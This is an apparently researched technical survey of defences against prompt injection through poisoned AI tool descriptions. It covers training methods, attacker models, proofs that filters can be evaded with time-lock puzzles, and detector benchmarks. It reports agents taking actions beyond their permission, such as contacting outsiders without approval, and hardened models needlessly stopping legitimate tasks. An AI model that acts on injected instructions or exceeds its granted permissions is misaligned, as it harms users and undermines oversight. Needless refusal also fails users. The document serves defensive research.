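Chen and colleagues used DPO to train Meta-SecAlign, the pair of hardened models that Dai and colleagues later tested on poisoned descriptions. The training data contains no tool descriptions. Chen and colleagues started with Cleaned Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers, selected the examples that include data to work on, and made 19,157 preference pairs from them. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a named dish, and the data contains the word "Omelette" and a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred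 response gives the recipe, and the rejected one answers the question about yoga.

The data arrives in its own message type, the input role, separate from the system and user roles. The software that assembles the messages should stop text in the input role from ending its message and starting a trusted one. Attackers can still imitate this with ordinary characters, so a tenth of the training examples contain a fake reply followed by a new instruction.

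Meta-SecAlign corrects two faults in SecAlign, an earlier training method. One was that SecAlign placed all its simulated injections at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, that was often the user's request, and the model returned an empty answer. Meta-SecAlign places about half the injections at the start. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in settings such as banking and travel, this change alone raised the share of tasks completed with no attack present from 15.5% to 84.5%.

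The other change in Meta-SecAlign is that the undefended model itself writes the responses, whereas SecAlign took them from an old dataset. The model writes the preferred response from the clean input and the rejected response from the injected command alone. Using GPT-5 instead gave worse results, even though it is a stronger model. Only 57.7% of clean AgentDojo tasks succeeded, and the attack success rate on InjecAgent, a test with about 1,000 cases of injected tool results, was 28.5% instead of 0.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between GPT-5's style and that of the model being trained.

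Their main results are for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Version | Clean AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success rate | InjecAgent attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.8% | 14.7% | 53.8% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

SecAlign's perfect scores mean little because the agent could hardly complete any tasks. Meta-SecAlign's large gain on clean tasks is specific to this Llama model, whose undefended version often produced no executable call or kept restarting. The result for Qwen3.6-27B is more typical. Clean tasks completed fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. In the AgentDojo tests, the agent also repeated the user's request after each tool result, which helps both defended and undefended models. An adaptive attack that used the model's own gradients still succeeded against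 Meta-SecAlign-70B 47.1% of the time on a simpler test.

Chen and colleagues place the available tools and their calling conventions in the system prompt, which they treat as trusted, rather than in the input role. They state that their method can't protect an agent that must itself determine which part of the input to follow, and a poisoned description puts the agent in that position. They place injections randomly to teach the model to ignore instructions only when they appear in the input role. If the training works as designed, it should not change how the model responds to a poisoned description.

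A developer could move the descriptions into the input role. But the model has learned to take no instructions from that role, so it might also disregard honest advice about when to use a tool.

### RAISED: matching the model's own clean behaviour

Dhouib and colleagues found that hardened models can stop at a step that a tool's result legitimately requires. In one task, a user asked an agent to change a password, and the service sent a verification code that the agent could read with its tools. The undefended model read the code and changed the password. A hardened version stopped and asked the user for the code, despite an instruction to complete the task without help.

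The team used Google's Gemma-4-12B to compare training methods on seven harmless tasks of this kind. The model left four tasks unfinished after training with the Meta-SecAlign recipe, which they call SecAlign++, and all seven after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to copy fixed responses. The team chose the tasks to illustrate the problem, so the results don't measure how common it is. They attribute the failures to training that constantly pushes the model away from acting on injected directions in tool results and gives it few examples where acting on such directions is right.

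RAISED starts by having a frozen copy of the model create the training data. The copy writes a small working environment with three to six tools, a user request and a program that checks for success. It then solves the task through ordinary tool calls. For tasks that pass the checks, it writes injections and places them in some of the tool results, without access to the user's request. This repeats until there are 10,000 solved tasks.

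In many of these tasks, the agent can succeed only by acting on something it learns from a tool, such as a corrected record number in an error message. In some, the legitimate guidance is deliberately written to resemble an injection. Benign examples like these are meant to keep the model from learning the shortcut of ignoring anything in a tool result that sounds like an order.

The next stage is self-distillation, in which a trainable copy of the model learns to reproduce the frozen copy's predictions. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the frozen model's probability distribution for token *i*, given the clean history of the task. The trainable model receives a history *h′<sub>i</sub>*, which is either clean or injected, in roughly equal proportions. Its target is *q<sub>i</sub>* in both cases:

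$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The expectation averages over the solved tasks τ, and *v* runs over the possible next tokens. For example, with only two possible tokens, the frozen model might give them 90% and 10%, and the trainable model, after reading an injection, 30% and 70%. The divergence is then 0.79, and it falls to zero only when the two distributions match. So the model has to restore the probability of the correct call, whereas in DPO it can be enough to lower the probability of the hijacked call.

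Self-distillation should also preserve the model's behaviour elsewhere. Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma with each method on the same data, then measured how far its predictions had shifted on 500 general questions with no tools or injections. The shift, measured by KL divergence, was about 30 times as large with DPO as with self-distillation.

For the hardened models, the table shows averages over three training runs. In the AgentDyn benchmark, third-party content may contain both injections and legitimate instructions, much as a tool description can.

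| Model and training | AgentDojo, clean tasks completed | AgentDojo, attack success rate | AgentDyn, clean tasks completed | AgentDyn, attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, undefended | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemma, Meta-SecAlign recipe | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma, RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron, undefended | 48.5% | 11.7% | 25.0% | 17.6% |
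| Nemotron, Meta-SecAlign recipe | 50.2% | 4.0% | 22.2% | 7.8% |
| Nemotron, RAISED | 50.2% | 0.5% | 25.0% | 1.9% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the team gave the Meta-SecAlign recipe about 5,000 general examples and gave RAISED 10,000 tool-use tasks. However, when they trained both methods on the same data, self-distillation still preserved more ability to complete agent tasks. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so the results don't show how either method performs against an adaptive attacker.

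Dhouib and colleagues also ran Prompt Guard 2 on the same tool results. On AgentDojo with Gemma, it reduced the attack success rate to 16.1%, but it also cut the share of user tasks completed under attack from 64.0% to 42.9%. The detector removed every flagged result entirely, including the information the agent needed. With RAISED, the agent completed 80.5% of user tasks under attack.

RAISED treats only tool results as untrusted, and the list of tools is identical in the clean and injected versions of each task. The same loss could be applied to tool descriptions. The frozen model would get the honest description and the trainable model the poisoned one, with the honest call as the target for both. Dhouib and colleagues did not test this.

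### Reinforcement learning against generated attacks

Meta-SecAlign and RAISED both use a fixed set of injections. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model can overfit to the patterns in such a set and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Reinforcement learning makes it possible to train against an attacker that also improves. OpenAI has described one such attacker, a language model trained to find injections that work on a browser agent. For GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026, the company trained an attacker and a group of defender models at the same time. One round has five steps:

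1. The training program selects an ordinary agent task, a defender and a place for the attack, usually a tool result. It gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agent leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender and revises it before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by exceeding a length limit. A rejected attack earns no reward.
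4. The defender resumes the task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes the user's task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models so that the behaviour that earned rewards becomes more likely.

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning doesn't need preferred and rejected responses in advance, because the outcome of the task determines the reward. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses.

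OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back whole types of task for testing, including agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of attacks on these held-out tests. On scenarios from a 2025 public injection contest, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that GPT-Red broke the earlier GPT-5.1 in 84% of such scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

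The announcement also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Direct injections arrive in the conversation itself, so the figure is a poor guide to attacks that come through tools. All the results are OpenAI's measurements of its own product.

Rewarding the defender for completing the task serves the same purpose as the benign examples in RAISED, because a model that refused everything would never receive that reward. OpenAI reports no loss of general capability and no improper refusals, but its announcement gives no figures.

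GPT-Red's training covers tool results and ordinary files but not tool descriptions. For instance, the attacker can change part of a web page that the defender reads, but not the function or format of the search tool. In the direct-injection tasks, the attack is in a lower-ranked message, and the defender must follow a higher-ranked one. But a poisoned description in a developer message outranks the user, so learning to obey the higher-ranked message would not help and might make the defender more likely to comply with the attack.

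To extend any of these methods to tool metadata, a developer would need both poisoned descriptions and many legitimate ones containing instructions that the model should follow, such as "use this tool first". Without the legitimate ones, the model could improve its training score by discounting every instruction in the tool list. It would then choose the wrong tool or ignore a real restriction on a tool's use.

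### What the deployer of a closed model cannot change

A company that runs an open-weight model can do this training itself. Meta-SecAlign-70B took seven hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors, and the 8-billion-parameter version took less than half an hour on eight H100s. The company can also adjust the strength of the defence afterwards. Chen and colleagues trained with LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds a small correction:

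$$W_{\text{LoRA}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices *A* and *B* contain what the model learned in training, and *r* sets their size. Lowering α moves the model back towards its undefended version without retraining. On Llama-3.3-70B, raising α steadily reduced the average attack success rate, with only a small loss of utility.

The deployer of a closed model has no such control, and can't add its own tool descriptions to the training data as benign examples. It also can't change the ranking, since OpenAI reserves the system level for itself. A deployer can write a developer instruction that tool descriptions may govern only the use of their own tools. But this instruction has the same rank as a tool description in a developer message, and under the Model Spec a later message overrides an earlier one of equal rank. On a literal reading, a description in a later developer message could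 therefore cancel the instruction. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

A deployer learns less from testing a closed model than from testing an open one. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT and Gemini models through their public interfaces, they warned that these services may include hidden defences outside the model. A deployer can find out whether the service currently resists a set of poisoned descriptions, but not whether the model's training or a separate filter is responsible. The provider can also change either one later.

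## Theoretical arguments about the limits of each defence

Better training data could fix many weaknesses of today's detectors and hardened models. Some researchers argue that each defence also has limits that training can't remove, because the defence lacks the needed information or computing power.

### What the description alone leaves open

Suppose the description of an email tool directs the agent to copy every message to the team's archive. This suits a user who is answering customers for the team, but it is a leak if the user is writing to a doctor. A detector that reads only the description has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, and one of the two answers is wrong. If the direction is legitimate in a share *q* of sessions, the detector's error rate on this description is at least:

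$$\min(q,\ 1-q)$$

With *q* = 0.9, the best the detector can do is pass the description and be wrong in a tenth of sessions. More training data would not lower that error rate. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues more generally that an injection's security properties depend on the user's authorised task and the surrounding system as well as the injected words.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested this problem in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* with 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had permission to reply, and the other only invited a reply. They paired each email with two user requests, one that allowed only reading and one that allowed replies. Meta's original Prompt Guard detector had an AUC of 0.43 at telling the two versions apart, and its successor had 0.59, where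 0.5 is chance.

Those scores are weaker evidence for the information argument than they seem. The two versions differ in wording, so a detector trained on false claims of permission could probably learn to separate them. Meta also built Prompt Guard 2 for explicit jailbreaks, which these emails don't contain. The test's design is stronger evidence than the scores. The same email warranted a reply under only one of the two user requests, so no verdict based on the email alone could be right for both.

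A detector that flagged every instruction would miss nothing, but it would be useless because benign tool descriptions contain instructions too. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), the detector PromptLocate flagged every benign tool description for roughly this reason.

A client could instead run its detector after the user makes a request and include that request in the input. It would then have to scan the description for every request rather than once per version. Including the request would settle the doctor's case, but not whether the archive address belongs to the user's company. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares spotting a well-developed injection to spotting a lie, "often without necessary context". A hardened model has the user's request, but it too usually lacks the facts about the tool.

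The argument doesn't apply to every poisoned description. A tool that adds numbers has no legitimate reason to collect private keys, whatever the user's task, so a detector can flag such a description without context.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

A detector could also have all the relevant text but be too weak to analyse it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit of this kind for filters that check prompts before a language model processes them. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, some attacker can make some model produce harmful output using prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the harmless ones.

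The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. The creator of a puzzle can make it quickly, but anyone else needs a long series of steps to solve it. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver has to square a number *r* over and over, *t* times:

$$f(n,r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

The number *n* is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows them can take a shortcut. Decades of experience suggest that nobody else can find one, though this hasn't been proved. In the proof, the puzzle's solution unlocks a harmful instruction, and both the puzzle and the locked instruction are hidden in the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking text. A model with time for *t* steps can recover the instruction, but a much faster filter can't detect that the text contains a puzzle.

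Applied to a detector with detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, the formal theorem gives:

$$|d - f| \le \lambda^{-c}$$

Here λ is a security parameter that sets the size of the numbers in the puzzle, and *c* is a positive constant. The right-hand side shrinks as λ grows, so the detector does barely better than flagging texts at random. The bound holds for any detector whose running time is well below *t*<sup>ε</sup>, for some ε between 0 and 1.

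How widely the theorem applies depends on three assumptions. One is that the detector is much weaker than the agent's model. This fits a detector with 86 million parameters that has to return a result within milliseconds. It fits less well when a scanner uses a language model as large as the agent's, or when a registry scans each description once and can spend an hour on it, while the agent has to solve the puzzle as the user waits.

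Ball and colleagues also assume a particular kind of model, one they construct to look for puzzles in its input and solve them. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that an outside filter ought to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. That standard is fair for an auditor who distrusts the model. A company protecting an ordinary agent from a third-party tool has a narrower problem because, as far as anyone knows, its model has no hidden puzzle-solving mode.

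The assumption about variety matters most for tool descriptions. Ball and colleagues require the harmless texts to have high entropy:

$$H = -\sum_z P(z)\log_2 P(z)$$

Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no choices, or bits, needed to single out one text, and the puzzle has to fit within that number. Suppose *n* has 2,048 bits, a common size in cryptography. Then *r* needs about 2,048 bits, and the disguised form of *n* needs nearly as many. At about one bit per character, a rough estimate for English, the text would need about 4,000 characters to hold both, plus more for the locked instruction. A 200-character description is about a twentieth of that length.

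The calculation doesn't rule out such an attack, because an attacker could use smaller numbers against a fast detector or spread the text over all of a server's tools, and MCP sets no limit on length. But the theorem describes what happens as the numbers grow large, so it gives no guarantee for a description of one or two sentences.

Ball and colleagues' 2026 conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, adds small experiments with jailbreak prompts. About 34% of 1,097 prompts got past Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta. When the prompts were encoded so that the model would first have to decode them, between 66% and 88% got past, depending on the encoding. But an attack that passes the filter must also work on the agent, and Shaikh and Montaruli's encoded payloads never worked on the agents they tested.

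Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to the model's weights and about as much computing power as the model itself. Their theorem supports this for a guarantee against every possible model and attacker. It doesn't predict how many real poisoned descriptions will get past a small detector.

A filter that rewrites text instead of blocking it faces similar limits. Ball and colleagues extend their result to some filters of this kind, and *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion. It gives each prompt a danger score and considers a rewriter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged and turns similar prompts into similar outputs. Prompts just below the danger threshold pass through unchanged, so by continuity some prompt exactly at the threshold must do so too. No such rewriter can therefore bring every prompt below the threshold.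 The result does not apply to an ordinary detector, which either blocks or passes a text, because its response jumps at the threshold. It also excludes safety training, so it does not limit a hardened model.

### When the agent's model can't tell either

Ball and colleagues argue that judgement has to be part of the model. But a model with ample computing power can still lack the facts it needs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove this with a simple argument about two situations. In one, the archive address in the email tool's description belongs to the user's company, and sending the copy is right. In the other, it belongs to an attacker. Their theorem has these premises:

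- The agent decides only on what it observes, which includes evidence it has verified and claims it hasn't.
- The action is appropriate in one situation and inappropriate in the other.
- An attacker can bring about the inappropriate situation without changing anything the agent observes.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts on this observation. Since the observation is the same in both situations, so is *p*:

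$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{acts for the attacker}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses a legitimate action}} = 1$$

At least one of the two errors has a probability of 50% or more. An agent that always responds in the same way is certain to make one of them. Training can change *p* but not the sum of the two error probabilities.

The proof is sound but conditional. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. If the agent can look up the address in a reliable company directory, its observations in the two situations differ and the theorem no longer applies. The claim in the paper's title that agents "may always" fall for injections rests on a further, informal argument that attackers can invent an unlimited range of plausible contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them.

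The sum also gives the two errors equal weight, which a developer needn't do. Suppose one in 1,000 descriptions that look like this is poisoned, and count the harm of one needless refusal as 1. If a leak is 100 times as harmful, the expected harm is 0.1 from acting and about 1 from refusing, so the agent should act. If a leak is 10,000 times as harmful, the expected harm from acting rises to 10, so the agent should refuse or ask the user. A sensible policy can greatly reduce the harm caused by the ambiguity, even though the ambiguity remains.

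This theorem gives no reason to prefer a detector, because a detector that reads only part of what the agent reads can't distinguish two situations that look identical to the agent. To distinguish them, it would need evidence that the agent lacks, such as the tool's source code or an earlier approved version of the description.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a theorem about models that represent instructions and data in the same way, as today's language models do. According to the theorem, safety training can improve these models' average behaviour but can't guarantee resistance in the worst case.

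An agent may have the information it needs and still not use it. In the email test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Llama-3.3-70B a request that required only reading, but it replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of those that didn't. The hardened Meta-SecAlign version did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. The researchers suggest that its training may have suppressed responses to typical injection patterns without teaching it to judge what the user had authorised.

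An attacking model then rewrote the emails repeatedly, mostly to make it seem that the user had already approved the reply. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate rose from 0.67% to 96.7% across 150 scenarios. However, the agent was instructed to send emails directly when appropriate instead of asking the user, which removed one of the checks that could have resolved the ambiguity.

Their own experiments without an attacker give some reason to be less pessimistic than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond its permission, but only 7.0% when it had already handled some legitimate requests. In another test, GPT-5.2 contacted outsiders without approval in 65% of cases, which fell to 12% once the user had said that such messages needed approval. Two other models stopped entirely. Clearer permissions evidently help, though an attacker could also forge the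 history.

Two months before the paper appeared, OpenAI had instead proposed assuming that some manipulation will succeed and limiting the damage. ChatGPT detects when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then blocks the transmission or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation. A host could apply the same check to the archive address, regardless of the tool description. *The Devil is in the Context* points out that such restrictions still leave some cases to judgement, such as when the attacker is an insider or the system has mislabelled a source.

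### False alarms across many tools

The remaining limits follow from arithmetic. False alarms outnumber correct alerts by even more when poisoned descriptions are rarer than the one in a hundred assumed earlier. If a registry holds ten among 10,000, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1.3% will flag about 130 benign descriptions. Even if it also catches all ten poisoned ones, only 7% of its alerts will be correct. In general, if a share *b* of descriptions is poisoned, the share of correct alerts is:

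$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

If about one in 1,000 tool descriptions is poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of them would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half its alerts to be correct. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection systems in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) contends that the field still hasn't settled what counts as a low enough rate. For the same reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares injection detectors at a false-positive rate of 1% as well as at their default thresholds.

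The 1.3% false-alarm rate comes from Dai and colleagues, who used 75 MCPTox items. It presumably reflects one false alarm per detector, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

A user who connects many tools is exposed to many chances of error. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm among *k* benign tools is:

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If a detector wrongly flags 1.3% of harmless tool descriptions and its errors are independent, an agent with 40 harmless tools has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.13% per description.

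The errors are probably not independent. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of injection detectors, found that they wrongly flagged some harmless text containing security-related vocabulary, with scores close to certainty. Someone who connects password managers and vulnerability scanners may therefore get several false alarms, while someone with calendar and weather tools gets none. The probability of at least one false alarm among 40 tools could range from 1.3%, if false alarms always occur together, to 52%, if they never do, although the average number of false alarms is 0.52 in every case.

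The 41% also does not apply afresh each time the user starts work. Most trained detectors always give the same text the same score, so a fixed set of tools either triggers a false alarm every time or never does. Once someone has reviewed the flagged description, the client can store the decision until the text changes.

A hardened model raises no alarms, but if training makes it slightly worse at using tools, the extra mistakes accumulate in the same way. If training adds a 1% chance of a mistake to each tool call, a task with ten calls has a 9.6% chance of at least one extra mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent.

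### When two defences multiply

A developer who runs a detector in front of a hardened model hopes that each will stop what the other misses. Let *m* be the share of attacks that the detector misses, and *s* the attack success rate of the hardened model on its own. The share that gets past both is:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = m \times s_m$$

Here *s<sub>m</sub>* is the hardened model's attack success rate on the attacks that the detector missed. If the two defences fail independently, *s<sub>m</sub>* equals *s*, and the combined success rate is the detector's miss rate multiplied by *s*. For example, if the detector misses 20% of attacks and 10% of attacks work on the model, only 2% get past both. But if the detector misses every attack that works on the model, 10% get through, the same as with no detector.

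Failures can overlap even when neither defence affects the other, because some kinds of attack are harder for both. In this invented example, the failures are independent within each kind of payload:

| Payload | Share of attacks | Detector misses | Hardened model succumbs | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding | 80% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Specification-style | 20% | 80% | 42% | 33.6% |
| All attacks | 100% | 20% | 10% | 6.8% |

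Multiplying the overall rates would give an estimate of 2%, less than a third of the true figure. An attacker who noticed the pattern and used only specification-style payloads would succeed 33.6% of the time.

There is reason to expect some overlap in practice, because developers train both defences largely on injected orders and neither defence can usually check whether a tool's documentation is true. But a hardened model also has the user's request, which may expose an attack that the detector missed. Estimating *s<sub>m</sub>* requires testing both defences on the same attacks, as Dai and colleagues did.

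Combining the two defences can also disrupt more legitimate calls than using either alone. If the detector wrongly blocks a needed tool 1.3% of the time and the hardened model mishandles 2% of legitimate calls, independent errors would disrupt about 3.3% of calls, nearly the sum of the two rates.

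## Tests of detectors on labelled tool descriptions

The calculations above use a detection rate and a false-positive rate. Researchers estimate both by running a detector on tool descriptions they have labelled as poisoned or benign. Detection rates in the published tests range from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from the choice of attacks, because one detector can catch every example of one attack and none of another.

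### A perfect score on one benchmark

The best results come from a comparison Mattsson and colleagues published in April 2026. They held back 142 descriptions for testing, 94 benign ones from public code repositories and 48 poisoned ones from MCPTox. Three trained models classified all of them correctly: BERT, the support vector classifier and a BiLSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text word by word in both directions.

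| Method | Poisoned descriptions caught | Benign descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, support vector classifier and BiLSTM, each trained on the task | 48 of 48 | 0 of 94 |
| Cisco's YARA rules, unmodified | 10 of 48 | 6 of 94 |
| BERT without training on the task | 2 of 48 | 16 of 94 |

The rules had an accuracy of 69.0%, meaning they classified that share of all descriptions correctly. This figure makes them look better than they were, because about two-thirds of the descriptions were benign and a program that never flagged anything would have reached 66.2%.

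Even a perfect score on a sample this small leaves room for a fair number of errors. If a detector makes a mistake in a share *p̂* of *n* cases, the Wilson interval, a standard estimate of where the true error rate lies, has these limits:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

At a 95% interval (*z* = 1.96), a detector that raises no false alarms on 94 benign descriptions could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 3.9%, and one that misses none of 48 attacks could have a true miss rate of up to 7.4%. If one description in a hundred is poisoned and the false-positive rate is 3.9%, about four in five alerts would be false even if the detector missed nothing.

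The interval also depends on the test descriptions resembling those a detector will process in use, which is the bigger concern here. Mattsson and colleagues set the test descriptions aside before paraphrasing, so no paraphrase of one could end up in the training data. But every attack in both the training and test sets came from MCPTox, which has about eleven poisoned descriptions per server. The team apparently split the collection by description and not by server, so most test attacks probably closely resembled attacks in the training set. The researchers also measured the similarity between classes of text and found that the benign class was clearly distinct from every attack class.

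In a harder version of the task, the models also had to name the type of attack, with ten types plus a benign class. The support vector classifier got 91.5% of the labels right and BERT 88.7%, and most of their mistakes confused one type of attack with another. The only miss by a trained model came from the support vector classifier, which labelled one attack that leaked private data as benign, though it had caught all 48 in the simpler task.

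Mattsson and colleagues go further than their comparison supports when they conclude that trained models make rules like Cisco's largely obsolete. The models had learned from more than 400 MCPTox attacks, while nobody had adjusted the rules to MCPTox. They also tried their detector on Claude Skills, packages of written instructions that extend what Anthropic's models can do. They report some success, without figures, but say that an effective detector would need training data from skills. This is weak evidence that what the models learned is tied to the kind of text they were trained on.

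Most attacks in MCP-Guard's test set may also use templates that appear in its training set. Its designers, Xing and colleagues, kept a fifth of their 5,258 labelled records, or roughly 1,050, for testing. In their attack collection, 97% of the entries are 38 jailbreak templates filled in with different requests. If the 2,153 attacks they used have the same make-up, each template supplies about 55 of them, and a random split would put about 44 in the training set and 11 in the test set. Recognising a familiar template with a new request inside is much easier than recognising a new way of poisoning a description.

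The results for MCP-Guard's rules and language-model judge depend less on this overlap, since neither learned from the training set. But these results are little evidence of how well either detects false documentation, because the collection contains very few examples of it.

### A rule-based scanner and ten public servers

Shaikh and Montaruli tested a much simpler scanner, which uses three fixed checks rather than a trained model. When a tool registers, the scanner looks for instruction patterns (such as a command followed by a tool name or web address), encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the 95 descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten public MCP servers, including the MCP project's reference servers and GitHub's.

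The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%) and flagged nine of the 125 benign descriptions (7.2%). The instruction check made all 20 detections. The length check flagged two of the same scenarios, and the check for encoded text found nothing because the encoded payloads used a scheme it didn't cover. Removing the length and encoded-text checks would have kept every detection and cut the false positives from nine to six.

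Six of the nine false alarms were for descriptions that legitimately named another tool on the same server. Ignoring these references would probably have removed those six false alarms, leaving three in 125. But the detector might then have missed some attacks it had caught, because about half of the successful attacks in the study worked through a tool on the malicious server.

The 95% Wilson interval for the 7.2% false-positive rate runs from 3.8% to 13.1%, or an average of 1.5 to 5.2 false alarms for someone with 40 benign tools. The true uncertainty is wider because the 125 descriptions come from only ten servers, and a developer who refers to sibling tools in one description is likely to do so in others.

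The 44.4% detection rate is harder to interpret. Some of the 25 missed scenarios put the payload outside the description, such as in a tool's result, where no scan of descriptions could find it, so the rate for descriptions that contained a payload is probably higher. But Shaikh and Montaruli built both the scanner and the scenarios, and its patterns might match fewer of someone else's attacks. The other misses included payloads phrased as a statement of policy, written in another language or built around a file path. The researchers call description scanning a partial control and recommend checking tool results as well.

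### Five detectors on the same tools

Most of the attacks in Dai and colleagues' experiments add text to a tool's benign description, so the poisoned and benign texts share much of their wording. This removes some of the difference in authorship that may have helped the models trained on MCPTox. The table gives the experiments' results on 75 MCPTox cases. Enhanced-1 is a fixed template that puts the added instruction inside emphasis tags, and the other three attacks are described at the start.

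| Detector or scanner | Benign descriptions flagged | Combined | Enhanced-1 | AttackMove | GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco MCP Scan | 1.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 13.3% |
| Protect AI | 1.3% | 84.0% | 33.3% | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| MCP-Shield | 1.3% | 10.7% | 100.0% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 1.3% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 0.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% | 42.7% | 13.3% |

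Prompt Guard 2's detection rate varied so much by attack type that a single overall figure would mean little. It caught every Combined attack, which is consistent with its training on phrases that cancel earlier instructions, but almost none of the others. MCP-Shield, a free scanner for MCP, had nearly the opposite result. Prompt Guard's 1.3% on AttackMove partly reflects the test set-up, because that attack used Prompt Guard's verdicts to refine its wording.

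Cisco's scanner flagged 13 of 75 descriptions for each of three attacks with very different wording, and 10 for GRAFT. A likely explanation for the similar counts is that some of its rules match the value the attacker wants to insert, such as a sensitive file path, and not the instruction around it. Such rules can also catch a specification-style payload if the value itself is suspicious. The detection rates are roughly in line with the April comparison, where Cisco's rules caught 10 of 48.

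To see what the detectors responded to, Dai and colleagues counted features of the wording in ten attack methods. The number of words such as "ignore" and "enforce" had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of attacks that at least one of the five detectors flagged. With only ten methods, the 95% interval for that correlation is wide, from about 0.07 to 0.91. Length had a weak negative correlation with the share flagged (−0.27), so longer poisoned descriptions were, if anything, flagged less often. GRAFT's descriptions averaged only 70 tokens and almost never used overriding language. None of the five detectors flagged any of them on the study's two smaller benchmarks.

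The false-positive rates are low, at 0% to 1.3%, but the samples are very small. The two smaller benchmarks have 16 and 18 cases. If the team tested one benign description per case, zero false alarms is compatible with true rates of up to 19.4% and 17.6%, respectively. The 1.3% rate is one false alarm in 75, which is compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 7.2%. These results don't firmly establish that the commercial products raise fewer false alarms than the simple scanner with its three checks. Cisco's rules flagged 6.4% of the repository descriptions in the April comparison, against 1.3% for its scanner here, but with so few flagged descriptions, chance could explain the difference.

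### Two opposite results for DataSentinel

DataSentinel is the exception in the false-positive table. It flagged 100%, 85.5% and 90.0% of benign descriptions on the three benchmarks, so Dai and colleagues left it out of their other tests. The last two percentages can't come from 18 and 75 descriptions, because 15 of 18 is 83.3% and 16 of 18 is 88.9%, while 67 of 75 is 89.3% and 68 of 75 is 90.7%. The team gives no denominators for the table and presumably ran DataSentinel on a different number of descriptions, but its false-positive rates would be too high at any plausible sample size.

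They attribute these rates to the instructions in honest descriptions, but in *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that DataSentinel's false-positive rate on 200 benign tools was between 0% and 1%. Two of the team had helped develop DataSentinel, so they were well placed to run it as intended.

The benign text may explain some of the gap. Jia and colleagues took their benign text from ToolBench, a benchmark of tools for everyday subjects such as weather, music and travel. The other team used tools from MCP servers for files, databases and software development, where a description is more likely to begin with a command like "execute". Differences in how the teams set up the detector could also explain some of the gap. Running both set-ups on the same descriptions would separate the two explanations.

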